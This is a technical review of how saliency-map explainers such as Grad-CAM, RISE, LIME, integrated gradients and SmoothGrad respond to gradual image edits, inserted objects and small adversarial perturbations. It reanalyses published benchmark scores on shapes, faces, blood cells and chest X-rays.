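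| Edit | Correlation | Grad-CAM | RISE | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, first 30° | Kendall | 0.967 / 0.733 | 0.833 / 0.383 | – |
| | Pearson | 0.958 / 0.888 | 0.935 / – | – |
| | Spearman | 0.991 / 0.865 | 0.932 / – | – |
| Fading contrast | Kendall | 0.999 / 0.926 | 0.887 / 0.788 | 0.580 / 0.580 |
| | Pearson | 0.879 / 0.891 | 0.941 / 0.938 | 0.709 / 0.709 |
| | Spearman | 1.000 / 0.979 | 0.981 / 0.939 | 0.717 / 0.717 |
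| Circle to triangle | Kendall | 0.586 / 0.523 | 0.947 / 0.784 | 0.633 / 0.633 |
| | Pearson | 0.671 / 0.644 | 0.916 / 0.527 | 0.667 / 0.667 |
| | Spearman | 0.646 / 0.541 | 0.947 / 0.909 | 0.719 / 0.719 |

The rotation scores stop at 30 degrees because the triangle looks the same again after a 120-degree turn. If a map turns with the triangle, its distances must therefore fall in the second half of the series. Grad-CAM's distances rose and fell this way, and its maps followed the triangle's edges.

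Within the first 30 degrees, Grad-CAM's distances almost always increased with the angle. The published correlations are consistent with a calculation over 16 images, perhaps one for every two degrees. These would form 120 pairs, of which Grad-CAM had two in the wrong order and RISE had ten. RISE followed the expected pattern apart from a few outliers, which are unsurprising because it draws new random masks for every image. LIME's maps did not change at all, probably because of the way it hides segments.

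As contrast faded, Grad-CAM's Kendall correlation was 0.999, so only two or three of the 4,950 pairs were in the wrong order. Grad-CAM's map is a weighted sum of activations inside the network, which shrink as the shape fades. But RISE had the higher Pearson correlation, so its distances grew more evenly. A RISE score includes the model's average confidence in the masked images, so the whole map can dim as that confidence falls. LIME's map could change only when a segment switched between for, against and zero.

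Huang and colleagues compared these distances with the strength of the fade but did not publish the classifier's confidence at each strength. The near-perfect score therefore shows that Grad-CAM's maps moved further from the reference map as the fade got stronger, but not that these changes matched changes in the classifier's confidence.

Grad-CAM's lead disappeared in the circle-to-triangle series, where RISE scored 0.947 on Kendall's correlation and Grad-CAM scored 0.586. Huang and colleagues attribute Grad-CAM's low score to its first few maps, which were empty, and to a slight drop in distance towards the end. The empty maps alone can't have mattered much, because Kendall's correlation stays above 0.99 when ten of 100 maps are identical and everything else is in order.

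The slight drop could account for most of the reduction in rank correlation, because this measure counts a tiny decline as heavily as a large one. A score of 0.586 requires about 1,000 pairs in the wrong order, and a very slight decline in distance over the last 45 images would alone produce 990. Grad-CAM may therefore have reacted strongly to the change of shape but scored lower because of a nearly flat stretch of the curve. However, its Pearson correlation was also only 0.671, so the rest of the curve can't have been close to a straight line.

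### Four faces gain glasses

For the face experiment, Huang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on 1,000 generated faces, half of them with glasses. It classified all 100 test faces correctly but misclassified some of the edited ones.

The detailed analysis covers four of the 48 series, one for each way the classifier can be right or wrong about the final image. In the true positive case, the face clearly gains glasses and the classifier's answer changes to "with glasses". In the false positive case, the face gains a frame without lenses, but the classifier answers "with glasses". In the false negative case, the glasses are convincing, but the classifier answers "no glasses". In the true negative case, the lenses are again missing and the classifier keeps answering "no glasses".

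This time the correlations are between map distance and the change in the classifier's confidence. As before, each cell gives the correlation for mean squared deviation first, then for Wasserstein distance.

| Case | Correlation | Grad-CAM | RISE | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | Kendall | 0.795 / 0.795 | 0.863 / 0.768 | 0.758 / 0.716 | 0.599 / 0.599 |
| | Pearson | 0.994 / 0.989 | 0.983 / 0.930 | 0.758 / 0.716 | 0.750 / 0.745 |
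| | Spearman | 0.884 / 0.884 | 0.965 / 0.913 | 0.908 / 0.893 | 0.820 / 0.829 |
| False positive | Kendall | 0.923 / 0.923 | 0.779 / 0.600 | – | – |
| | Pearson | 0.964 / 0.957 | – | 0.538 / 0.693 | – |
| | Spearman | 0.983 / 0.983 | 0.923 / 0.777 | – | – |
| False negative | Kendall | 0.795 / 0.808 | 0.863 / 0.884 | 0.884 / 0.886 | 0.421 / – |
| | Pearson | 0.983 / 0.984 | 0.927 / 0.866 | 0.972 / 0.981 | 0.520 / – |
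| | Spearman | 0.884 / 0.886 | 0.961 / 0.967 | 0.974 / 0.958 | 0.612 / – |
| True negative | Kendall | 0.847 / 0.807 | – | 0.695 / 0.758 | 0.617 / 0.617 |
| | Pearson | 0.832 / 0.851 | 0.616 / 0.897 | 0.957 / 0.907 | 0.616 / 0.616 |
| | Spearman | 0.939 / 0.924 | – / 0.480 | 0.842 / 0.887 | 0.801 / 0.801 |

At least one number is probably a misprint, because in the true positive case KernelSHAP has exactly the same Kendall and Pearson correlations under both distances, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

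In the true positive case, RISE and KernelSHAP highlighted the area of the glasses more darkly as the glasses appeared. Grad-CAM's maps also followed the classifier's confidence, but LIME's distances were erratic.

Grad-CAM's Kendall correlation of 0.795 and Spearman correlation of 0.884 are exactly what one gets if 12 of the 20 edited maps are equally far from the reference map and the other eight are in order except for one pair. Equal distances are very unlikely unless the 12 maps are identical, and the obvious explanation is that they were blank. The false negative scores fit the same pattern. With 12 ties, Kendall's correlation can't exceed 0.808 even if everything else is in perfect order.

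Those ties may not be a fault. Grad-CAM's Pearson correlation in the true positive case was 0.994, so differences among the 12 tied images can account for only about 1% of the total variance in confidence change. Grad-CAM's maps probably stayed the same while the classifier's output stayed almost the same, and the rank correlations were lower because the ties left 12 nearly equal values unranked.

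RISE put only 13 of 190 pairs in the wrong order, so it must have ordered most of those nearly equal images correctly. This may be because the classifier is less confident when a face is partly hidden, so its confidence in the masked images may have kept changing when its confidence in the whole face did not.

In the false positive case, all four explainers highlighted the brow and the bridge of the nose, which suggests that the classifier relied on the frame. Once the classifier's confidence levelled off, the distances from RISE, LIME and KernelSHAP began to scatter, although the heatmaps looked consistent. New random masks would produce this effect. Grad-CAM, which uses no random sampling, performed best in all six comparisons in this case.

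The false negative case poses the biggest problem for using these scores as evidence. RISE and KernelSHAP increasingly highlighted the right eye, while Grad-CAM highlighted the left cheek, which Huang and colleagues thought was a reasonable explanation for the classifier's mistake. But all three explainers had Pearson correlations above 0.92 with mean squared deviation, so the scores don't help in choosing between the two locations.

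In the true negative case, the model's confidence stayed low and stable, so there was little change for the maps to reflect. RISE's maps looked random, and KernelSHAP consistently highlighted both eyebrows. Grad-CAM had the highest Kendall and Spearman correlations of the four methods, even though its maps mostly switched back and forth between two patterns instead of changing continuously.

### How secure is Grad-CAM's first place?

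Huang and colleagues rank Grad-CAM "undoubtedly" first on quantitative measures, followed by KernelSHAP, RISE and LIME. But they rank KernelSHAP first by visual inspection, followed by RISE, Grad-CAM and LIME.

LIME's last place is fairly certain, except in the true negative case, where it did better than RISE on most scores. Grad-CAM's first place is less certain than the word "undoubtedly" suggests. The face table contains 24 comparisons, one for each combination of four cases, three correlations and two distances. Grad-CAM wins 15 of them, KernelSHAP five and RISE four. Grad-CAM wins all six comparisons in the false positive case, but only nine of the 18 in the other three cases. In the false negative case, it has the lowest rank correlations of any explainer except LIME.

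KernelSHAP and RISE are nearly tied for second place. KernelSHAP beats RISE in 13 of the 24 comparisons and loses in 11, and two of those losses involve the suspicious Pearson scores.

The 24 comparisons are also not independent, since they all come from four series. The other 44 series could show how much the scores vary from face to face, but Huang and colleagues did not publish averages or measures of spread for them. With only one face for each case, it is unclear whether RISE's failure in the true negative case is typical of such cases or specific to that face.

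Part of Grad-CAM's advantage may also come from how the experiment handled randomness. Grad-CAM was the only one of the four explainers that didn't depend on random masks, and its lead over RISE and LIME was largest where the confidence was nearly flat and sampling noise mattered most. Repeating the experiment with the same masks and segments throughout each series might well narrow the gap. But users who run these explainers with DIANNA's default settings will get the same kind of noise, so the scores still reflect ordinary use.

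The two rankings differ partly because they use different criteria. People judge a heatmap by where the highlight is and whether that location makes sense, and a highlight on the glasses makes sense to anyone who knows that glasses are being added. The scores depend only on whether the maps move away from the reference map in the right order. KernelSHAP's steady highlight on the eyebrows looks better than Grad-CAM's switching, but neither pattern shows which explainer described the classifier correctly.

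### Predictions for integrated gradients and SmoothGrad

No published study appears to have tested integrated gradients or SmoothGrad on the shape or glasses series. The predictions below are based on the methods' formulas and, in places, on Tětková and Hansen's results. They assume that the software computes the maps for the logit, keeps the signs of the scores, doesn't rescale the maps and reuses the same noise patterns for every image in a series.

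**Rotation.** Suppose the triangle's logit stays the same however far the image turns, so that f(Tx) = f(x) for every image x and rotation T. Differentiating both sides gives

$$\nabla f(Tx) = T\,\nabla f(x)$$

so the gradient map turns with the triangle. *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (2023) proves this for transformations that preserve distances between images, and proves a similar result for integrated gradients. A black baseline fits the argument well, because a rotated black image is still black. The exact SmoothGrad average should turn too, because its noise has the same distribution after any rotation.

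With such a classifier, both methods would pass the fairer test, in which researchers turn the map back before comparing it. Their scores on Huang and colleagues' test would probably be positive but lower than Grad-CAM's. Pixel-level maps can have very thin highlights. In a 64 × 64 image, a point 20 pixels from the centre moves about one pixel for every three degrees of rotation, so thin lines near the corners would soon stop overlapping with their old positions. The distance would rise steeply over the first few degrees and then flatten.

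Real networks are likely to do worse, because rotation affects their outputs and affects their gradients even more. Tětková and Hansen rotated the maps back before comparing them, and integrated gradients still scored only 0.209. If the maps lose most of their resemblance to the original in the first few steps, there will be little resemblance left to measure after that, and the order of the later distances could be close to random. SmoothGrad should reduce the sudden jumps, but it may not help much because it averages over changes in pixel values, not over small rotations.

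**Fading contrast.** Integrated gradients should do very well on this edit if the baseline has the same grey level as the background, because the map then fades to zero along with the shape. If the map fades steadily, its distance from the reference map grows at every step, which gives a Kendall correlation of 1.

Nothing in SmoothGrad's method makes its map fade as the shape's contrast falls. If the logit rises linearly with contrast, the gradient and the map stay the same at every stage. In a real network, most of the change would probably come near the end, when the shape becomes fainter than the noise. At 15% noise, the noisy copies of a shape at 5% contrast would look mostly like noise, even if the network could still recognise the shape in the clean image.

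Sarpong and Commey describe a smoothed model whose gradient is the signed SmoothGrad map. This model may stop responding to the shape before the real model does. If the distance grows at all, the predicted rank correlation is fairly high, and the predicted Pearson correlation is lower because most of the growth comes late.

Tětková and Hansen's brightness edit changes every pixel in the photograph, so it is related to a contrast edit but not the same. They measured the correlation between maps, which ignores a uniform change in strength. Integrated gradients scored 0.478, hardly better than the vanilla gradient, so the pattern of its map must have changed, not only its strength.

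Gradually changing a circle into a triangle should suit integrated gradients better than Grad-CAM. Integrated gradients keeps negative scores, so a circle that counts against "triangle" still gets a map, whereas Grad-CAM sets negative totals to zero. If the baseline matches the background, integrated gradients also gives a score of exactly zero to pixels that are no longer part of the shape. The map distance should therefore grow fairly steadily as more pixels change, although units switching on or off inside the network could interrupt this.

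SmoothGrad might react less. The gradient measures how a logit would change if a pixel became slightly brighter or darker, and brightening the places where a triangle has corners might raise the triangle's logit even when the image still shows a circle. The corners could then stand out in the map from the first image onwards. Such a map would be informative, but it might get a low score because it would change little in later images.

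**A face gains glasses.** With integrated gradients, the sum of the scores must rise with the logit, but the increase may not fall on the glasses. A black baseline would hide part of the effect of a black frame, so a white or grey baseline would be better.

Whether the software explained the logit or the confidence could determine SmoothGrad's result. If it explained the confidence, the map would strengthen and then fade in a series like the true positive case, so its Kendall correlation could be near zero even if the map highlighted the glasses correctly throughout. If it explained the logit, the correlation would depend on how much the network's gradients change as the glasses appear.

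In series where the confidence hardly changes, integrated gradients would avoid the random scatter that affected RISE, and SmoothGrad would avoid most of it by reusing its noise patterns. Jumps in the gradients can still affect both methods, so neither should be expected to match Grad-CAM in the false positive case.

### Blood cells under noise and blur

A more recent experiment also tested integrated gradients on gradual changes, though very different ones from the glasses. Kanamugire and Djoumessi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared explanations of three convolutional networks that detect malaria parasites in images of single blood cells. They degraded each image in six steps with random noise, black and white specks, or blur, and correlated each new map with the map of the clean image. They tested Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, Score-CAM (which weights feature maps without using gradients)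 and a gradient-based version of SHAP.

No method remained stable under heavy corruption. With mild corruption, the rank correlation between Grad-CAM's maps for the clean and corrupted images stayed above 0.9. Under severe random noise, the highlight moved well away from the original region. Blur damaged the maps and predictions less than noise did, probably because it removes fine texture but leaves the rough outline of the parasite.

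Kanamugire and Djoumessi treat changes in the maps as a loss of reliability, and they worry most about images whose map shifts while the prediction is still right. At the strongest noise, though, one network, EfficientNet-B0, fell to 51% accuracy, about the same as guessing. A map that stayed the same while the network lost the ability to find the parasite would be more suspicious than one that changed. They also found that the stability of Grad-CAM's maps closely followed the classifier's confidence. This is therefore partly encouraging, since Huang and colleagues' second definition requires something similar.

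### Vision transformers

There is even less evidence on vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and use a mechanism called attention to exchange information between them. Kanamugire and Djoumessi included one, ViT-B/16, in their accuracy tests but left it out of their main comparison of explanations because the explanation methods they chose were designed for convolutional networks. They still produced Grad-CAM maps for it and reported that these stayed focused on a small part of the parasite under random noise.

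A much larger test suggests that Grad-CAM can be far less steady on vision transformers. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) applied three small perturbations to each of 1,000 photographs and measured maximum sensitivity, where a lower score means a steadier map. Grad-CAM averaged 0.273 on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, but 1.939 on the vision transformer ViT-B/16. SmoothGrad rose from 0.242 to 0.699 and integrated gradients from 0.887 to 1.110. Each perturbation was a single small change, so the results don't show how the maps would behave over a long edit.

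Much of the difference probably comes from Grad-CAM's weights, which stay fixed in a network like ResNet-18 but can change with every edit in ViT-B/16. ViT-B/16 takes its answer from a separate "class token", a set of numbers that collects information from the patches, so the final patch grid gets no gradient. Nishankar and colleagues therefore had to apply Grad-CAM just before the last block, where the gradients pass through attention, which depends on the image. On Swin-B, a transformer without a class token, Grad-CAM scored 0.204, slightly steadier than on ResNet-50.

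Grad-CAM's good results in the face experiment may therefore not carry over to a classifier built on ViT-B/16. Even mirroring an image, which rarely changes what it shows, can disturb a transformer's maps. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) reports a stability score of only 0.14 under horizontal flipping for a ViT-B/16 with 93.6% accuracy. Training the network to keep its explanations consistent raised the score to 0.27.

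In a study of AI-image detectors, Kuturin and colleagues found a similar weakness. With random noise of only 0.03, integrated gradients and a transformer version of Grad-CAM reordered the importance of pixels almost arbitrarily. Attention rollout, an explainer made for transformers, had the opposite problem. Its maps barely changed across edited versions of the images, with a correlation of 0.9956.

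Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights from successive layers and doesn't use class scores, so for a given image it would produce the same map for "with glasses" and "no glasses". It can respond to glasses only if they change the attention weights. Even tiny changes in its map could still earn a perfect Kendall correlation in a test like Huang and colleagues' if they came in the right order.

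## Direct comparisons on inserted objects and small perturbations

Unlike Huang and colleagues, several studies have tested Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad side by side. However, these studies used single edits or changes too small for a person to notice, not gradual series. Pasting a whole dog into a photograph gives only the first and last images of a series, so it can show whether a saliency map reacts to the dog but not whether the map would change smoothly if the dog were added gradually. An imperceptible change is smaller than the first step of such a series.

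### Pasted dogs and two kinds of network

Saliency maps are hard to check because nobody knows which pixels a network relies on. In 2019, Yang and Kim partly got around this by training networks so that a feature mattered more to one than to another, though they could not set exactly how much it mattered to either.

The dataset has 100,000 images, each made by cutting an object out of a photograph and pasting it into a picture of a scene, such as a dog into a bamboo forest. There are ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene, with 1,000 images of each combination, so the kind of object doesn't help predict the kind of scene. The objects are between a third and half the size of the scene and are placed at random.

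They then trained two ResNet-50 networks on these images, one to name the object and the other to name the scene. To check what each network relied on, they removed the objects from some test images and replaced the scene with plain grey in others. The table shows each network's accuracy.

| Test images | Object network | Scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object in a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
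| Scene without an object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time, so each network was roughly at chance without the part of the picture it was trained to recognize. The scene network did slightly better without the objects, probably because they had covered useful parts of the scene.

Yang and Kim trained ten more scene networks to vary the importance of a dog in smaller steps. In the training images for the first network, every bamboo forest contained a dog and no other scene did. For each later network, dogs appeared in one more kind of scene, until every image for the tenth contained a dog. A dog is therefore strong evidence of a bamboo forest for the first network and no evidence for the tenth.

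### Three scores

All three of Yang and Kim's scores start from the average brightness of the saliency map inside a region c, such as the outline of the dog. They discard negative scores, rescale each map to run from 0 to 1, and compute

$$g_c(f, x) = \frac{1}{|c|} \sum_{i \in c} e_i(f, x)$$

where e_i is the map's score at pixel i, for network f and image x, and |c| is the number of pixels in the region. G_c(f) is the average of g_c over the images that the network classifies correctly.

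The model contrast score compares two networks on the same images:

$$\mathrm{MCS} = G_c(f_1) - G_c(f_2)$$

If the region matters more to f₁ than to f₂, this difference should be large. For the object network and the scene network, the region is the pasted object.

The input dependence rate compares two images on the same network. It is the share of image pairs in which the region is dimmer with the object than without it:

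$$\mathrm{IDR} = \text{share of pairs with } g_c(f, x_{\text{with}}) < g_c(f, x_{\text{without}})$$

For the scene network, a pasted object is less useful than the part of the scene it covers, so a good saliency method should have a high rate. Choosing regions at random gives a rate of about 50%.

The input independence rate uses a dog that has almost no effect on the network's output. If δ is the change to the image that adds this dog, the rate is

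$$\mathrm{IIR} = \text{share of images with } \frac{|g_c(f, x + \delta) - g_c(f, x)|}{g_c(f, x)} < 0.1$$

Yang and Kim chose the limit of 10% by eye, because they could clearly see larger differences in some of the maps.

To make such a dog, they start with the pixels of a real one and adjust them by gradient descent to minimise

$$\lVert f(x + \delta) - f(x) \rVert_2 - \eta \lVert \delta \rVert_2 + \text{penalties}$$

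The first term keeps all the logits close to their original values. The second rewards large changes to the image, since otherwise the easiest solution would be to add nothing. The penalties keep the pixel values valid and discourage changes outside the dog's outline. Yang and Kim also limit how much the pixels can differ from those of the original dog.

A saliency method needs to do well on more than one of these scores. A method that returned the same map for every image would have an input independence rate of 100% but would score zero on the other two. An edge map would have a model contrast of zero because it doesn't depend on the network.

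### When the network relies on the dog less and less

Grad-CAM had the highest model contrast of the saliency methods, both between the object and scene networks and across the ten networks trained with dogs. Only TCAV did better. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV, which measures how much a concept such as "dog" or "striped" influences a class but produces a single number rather than a map.

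SmoothGrad showed more contrast between the object and scene networks than the vanilla gradient did, and ranked just below Grad-CAM. Averaging over noise therefore seems to have revealed a real difference between the networks, as well as making the maps look cleaner.

The ten dog networks are the closest this benchmark comes to a gradual series, although the network changes rather than the image. As dogs became more common in training, Grad-CAM's highlight on the dog faded. The other saliency methods changed much less. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, barely changed, and the edges of the dog stayed visible throughout.

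To measure how well each method tracked the dog's importance, Yang and Kim removed the dog from images of bamboo forests and recorded the drop in each network's accuracy. They correlated these drops with each method's model contrast scores. Grad-CAM's correlation was again the highest among the saliency methods and close to TCAV's.

This is weaker evidence of gradual tracking than it sounds, because the dog's importance dropped abruptly between the sixth and seventh networks. Removing the dog lowered accuracy by 14 to 21 percentage points in the first six networks but changed it by at most two points in the last four. A score that stayed constant except for one drop after the sixth network would have a Pearson correlation of about 0.97 with these accuracy drops, while a score that fell by equal steps across the ten networks would reach only about 0.87. Grad-CAM clearly distinguished networks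 that used the dog from those that didn't, but a high correlation here doesn't show that it could rank the six that did.

Grad-CAM and the vanilla gradient had the highest input dependence rates, meaning they were the most likely to give the pasted object a lower score than the piece of scene it replaced. Yang and Kim point out that the vanilla gradient needs the least computation of the methods and that many others add steps to it. But the vanilla gradient had low model contrast, so it was worse at showing that one network relied on an object more than another did.

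### A dog that leaves the output unchanged

The methods performed worst on the specially adjusted dogs. Most of them, including integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, scored the dog much higher than the scene behind it in over 80% of the images, although the network's output was almost the same with and without the dog. Only Grad-CAM and the vanilla gradient largely avoided this.

Yang and Kim blame part of the problem on multiplying by the input. Integrated gradients multiplies a pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so with a black baseline, a visible object can stand out in the map only because its pixels are far from black.

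Inserting an object into an image can leave a linear model's output unchanged. Suppose the output is 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are pixels in a dark background, both with a value of 0.1. If a bright dog inserted over them raises both values to 0.9, the output stays at zero because the two changes cancel.

| | Without the dog | With the dog |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | 0 |
| Vanilla gradient | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, −0.5) |
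| Integrated gradients, black baseline | (0.05, −0.05) | (0.45, −0.45) |
| Average positive integrated gradients score | 0.025 | 0.225 |

The vanilla gradient passes the test because its map doesn't change. The average positive score from integrated gradients becomes nine times larger, far above the 10% limit.

Integrated gradients may not be wrong here. Compared with black, the first pixel raises the output by 0.45 and the second lowers it by 0.45. The signed scores add up to zero, as completeness requires, and the imbalance appears only when Yang and Kim discard the negative scores. But many heatmaps show only positive scores, and a person who saw one would probably conclude that the network relied on the dog. That would be wrong, because removing the whole dog would not change the output.

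Grad-CAM also discards negative values, but only after adding the positive and negative evidence in each cell. Much of the cancelling has already happened by then, which may be one reason Grad-CAM did better in this test.

SmoothGrad doesn't multiply by the input, so that step can't explain its failure. It may fail because its noise undoes the adjustment. Gradient descent finds pixel values that leave the output unchanged for one exact image, but SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of that image. The network may respond to the dog in those copies even though it doesn't in the image without noise.

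Yang and Kim argue that a method that fails on simple pasted objects will probably fail in harder cases too. That is plausible for mistakes caused by multiplying by the input, which can affect any bright object. However, a cut-out dog with a sharp outline is an unusual input for a network, and one adjusted by gradient descent is even more so. A pair of glasses that gradually fades in would raise fewer of these problems.

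### What people read from the maps

People may not notice when a saliency map responds correctly to a change in an image. Two years before the dog benchmark, Kim and colleagues tested whether people could tell from a map what a network relied on.

The experiment used photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a caption printed on it. Four networks were trained with different rates of wrong captions, so a network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both. The networks were then tested on photographs without captions. If a network still did well, it must have been relying on the picture.

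Fifty people recruited online looked at maps from two of the networks, one trained with captions that were always correct and the other with random captions. Each person completed six tasks, one for each combination of the three classes and two methods, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. In each task, they saw four photographs with their maps and rated the importance of the picture and of the caption from 1 to 10. They also rated their confidence.

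People using the maps correctly identified which of the two mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. If this figure comes from 300 independent answers (50 people with six tasks each), its margin of error is about six percentage points, so the result is indistinguishable from guessing. People were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

The two methods also never both led people to the right answer for the same class and network. For cabs, both networks relied mainly on the picture. But people thought the network trained with correct captions relied more on the caption than the picture, and they saw no clear difference between the two for the network trained with random captions.

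The experiment can't show whether the maps were bad or people misread them. Participants also didn't compare maps before and after a change, which might be easier than judging the importance of two things from one set of maps. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a viewer will draw the right conclusion from integrated gradients or SmoothGrad, even if the map changes when it should.

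### Tiny changes to chest X-rays

Researchers can also search for small image changes after which a saliency map no longer corresponds to the model's prediction. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024) did this in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, comparing seven methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, on 191,229 chest X-rays and 7,022 MRI images from a brain tumour dataset. The changes were hard to see. Two radiologists who tried to identify the altered X-rays in 270 pairs were right less than 44.8% of the time.

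The study tested sensitivity by using software to search for a tiny change to the image that altered the prediction but kept the saliency map as similar as possible. To test robustness, the software searched for a change that altered the map but not the prediction.

The researchers scored the results with prediction–saliency correlation, which they summarise in *Prediction–Saliency Correlation (PSC) for evaluating saliency methods in radiology AI* (2025). They measured the changes in the prediction and in the map with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they differ. They then computed the Pearson correlation between the two kinds of change. A value of 1 would mean the map always changes in proportion to the prediction.

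On the X-rays, the highest correlation for any method was 0.25 for sensitivity (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.38) and 0.12 for robustness (0.0 to 0.25). The table gives the results of four methods on two networks. The robustness figures are for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung.

| Method | Sensitivity, ResNet-152 | Sensitivity, DenseNet-121 | Robustness, ResNet-152 | Robustness, DenseNet-121 |
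|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

Integrated gradients was far behind Grad-CAM on one network and level with it on the other, while SmoothGrad was level with Grad-CAM on the first network and far behind it on the second. Testing only one of these networks would have produced a different ranking. The study reports identical sensitivity figures for all five diseases, although other results differ by disease. These figures may combine all five diseases, or someone may have copied them by mistake.

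These correlations can't be compared with Huang and colleagues' much higher scores for Grad-CAM, which reached 0.994 on a series of faces. Huang and colleagues let the map change freely as the glasses appeared, whereas Zhang and colleagues searched for images on which the map did not change. If that search had succeeded completely, every map change would be zero and the correlation would be undefined. The reported correlations therefore reflect only the map changes that the search failed to eliminate, and they don't predict how a map would respond to an ordinary edit.

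For atelectasis, ResNet-152's AUC fell from 0.83 to 0.02 or less. AUC is the chance that the network gives a higher score to a random X-ray with the disease than to a random one without it, so a value near zero means that the predictions had almost completely reversed. The average similarity (SSIM) between the original and new maps was 0.82 for Grad-CAM, 0.84 for integrated gradients and 0.79 for SmoothGrad. Chest X-rays look much alike, so maps of two different patients might also be fairly similar, and it would help to know the SSIM between such maps. Even so, a doctor who checked only the map would have had little warning that the prediction had changed.

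Zhang and colleagues explain how this is possible for the vanilla gradient. If the image changes by a small amount δ, then approximately

$$g(x + \delta) - g(x) \approx \delta \cdot \nabla g(x)$$

$$\nabla g(x + \delta) - \nabla g(x) \approx H \delta$$

where g is the logit, ∇g is its gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes. A change in the direction of the gradient can have a large effect on the logit. If the model is nearly linear in that direction, Hδ is close to zero and the map stays the same. As with a linear model, an unchanged gradient map can still be correct, so low sensitivity is not always a flaw in the explainer.

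Integrated gradients should be less prone to this failure, because completeness forces the total of its scores to fall with the logit. But Jensen–Shannon divergence compares distributions, so each map has to be rescaled to sum to 1. That removes the change in the total, which is the only reaction that completeness guarantees. Even a drop of 5 in the logit, spread over a 224 × 224 image, is only about 0.0001 per pixel, which is too small to see in a heatmap.

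In the robustness test, an attack tried to move each map's highlight to a region the researchers chose. It worked very well on the gradient methods and less well on Grad-CAM. For the five diseases on ResNet-152, the similarity between the new map and the target was 0.93 to 0.94 for integrated gradients, 0.78 to 0.86 for SmoothGrad and 0.61 to 0.73 for Grad-CAM. Although Grad-CAM's maps were harder to steer toward the target, they moved furthest from the originals. For atelectasis, the similarity to the original map was 0.23 for Grad-CAM, 0.44 for integrated gradients and 0.47 for SmoothGrad.

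An attack designed for one explainer doesn't always work on another. Zhang and colleagues took the images that misled integrated gradients on ResNet-152 and computed maps for them with other methods. The maps' similarity to the target was 0.89 for vanilla gradients, 0.60 for Grad-CAM and 0.27 for SmoothGrad. SmoothGrad seems to offer some protection against attacks designed for other explainers, perhaps because averaging over noise weakens changes tuned to exact pixel values.

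Zhang and colleagues also tested a commercial vendor's prototype without access to its internal workings. They lowered its AUC by 8.6% without affecting the saliency map.

*Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations* (Tan, 2025) proposes a later score with a similar aim, SenC, which compares how sensitive the prediction is to input features or neurons with how sensitive the explanation is to the same ones.

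### Is SmoothGrad steady or not?

Two benchmarks in 2026 led to opposite conclusions about whether SmoothGrad does well with small perturbations. One would expect it to, because its formula limits how fast its map can change.

Nishankar and colleagues ran a test on 1,000 photographs. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, by Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, compared 11 methods on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and ten sets of medical images. It used three networks: ResNet-50, the vision transformer ViT-Base, and CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. It included only images that the network classified correctly.

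Both benchmarks report maximum sensitivity, where lower scores are better. The scores in the last three rows come from the supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*.

| Study and network | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nishankar and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 0.273 | 0.887 | 0.242 |
| Nishankar and colleagues, ViT-B/16 | 1.939 | 1.110 | 0.699 |
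| Kowsar and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 0.575 | 0.350 | 0.773 |
| Kowsar and colleagues, ViT-Base | 0.400 | 0.256 | 0.897 |
| Kowsar and colleagues, CLIP | 0.299 | 0.339 | 0.814 |

SmoothGrad was steadier than Grad-CAM and integrated gradients on both networks that Nishankar and colleagues tested, but it was the least steady of all 11 methods on all three networks in Kowsar and colleagues' benchmark. The two studies also ranked Grad-CAM and integrated gradients in opposite orders on ResNet-50.

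How the software handles random noise could explain part of this. Kowsar and colleagues averaged gradients over 25 noisy copies of the image for each SmoothGrad map. If the software draws new noise for every map, and a pixel's gradient varies between copies by three times its true average, two maps of the same image will typically differ at that pixel by about 0.85 times that average.

New noise can't be the whole explanation, however. Kowsar and colleagues also tested a combination of integrated gradients and SmoothGrad that uses random noise, and it was steadier than either method alone on every network. It scored 0.196 on ResNet-50, 0.152 on ViT-Base and 0.204 on CLIP.

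It is also hard to tell how large these changes are. Kowsar and colleagues' formula gives the unnormalized distance between two maps whose values have been rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If that is the Euclidean distance, a score of 0.773 spread evenly over 224 × 224 pixels is a change of about 0.0035 per pixel, which is too small to see. Some software divides the distance by the overall magnitude of the original map, and the same score would then be a very large change. Dividing might also change the ranking, because maps with a few bright spots have a smaller magnitude than maps with broad highlights.

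On the medical images, the ranking depended on the model. On ViT-Base, SmoothGrad scored 0.041 or less on nine of the ten datasets, while Grad-CAM scored at least 0.293 on all ten, which reverses the ranking from the photographs. But on ResNet-50, Grad-CAM was steadier than SmoothGrad on eight of the ten.

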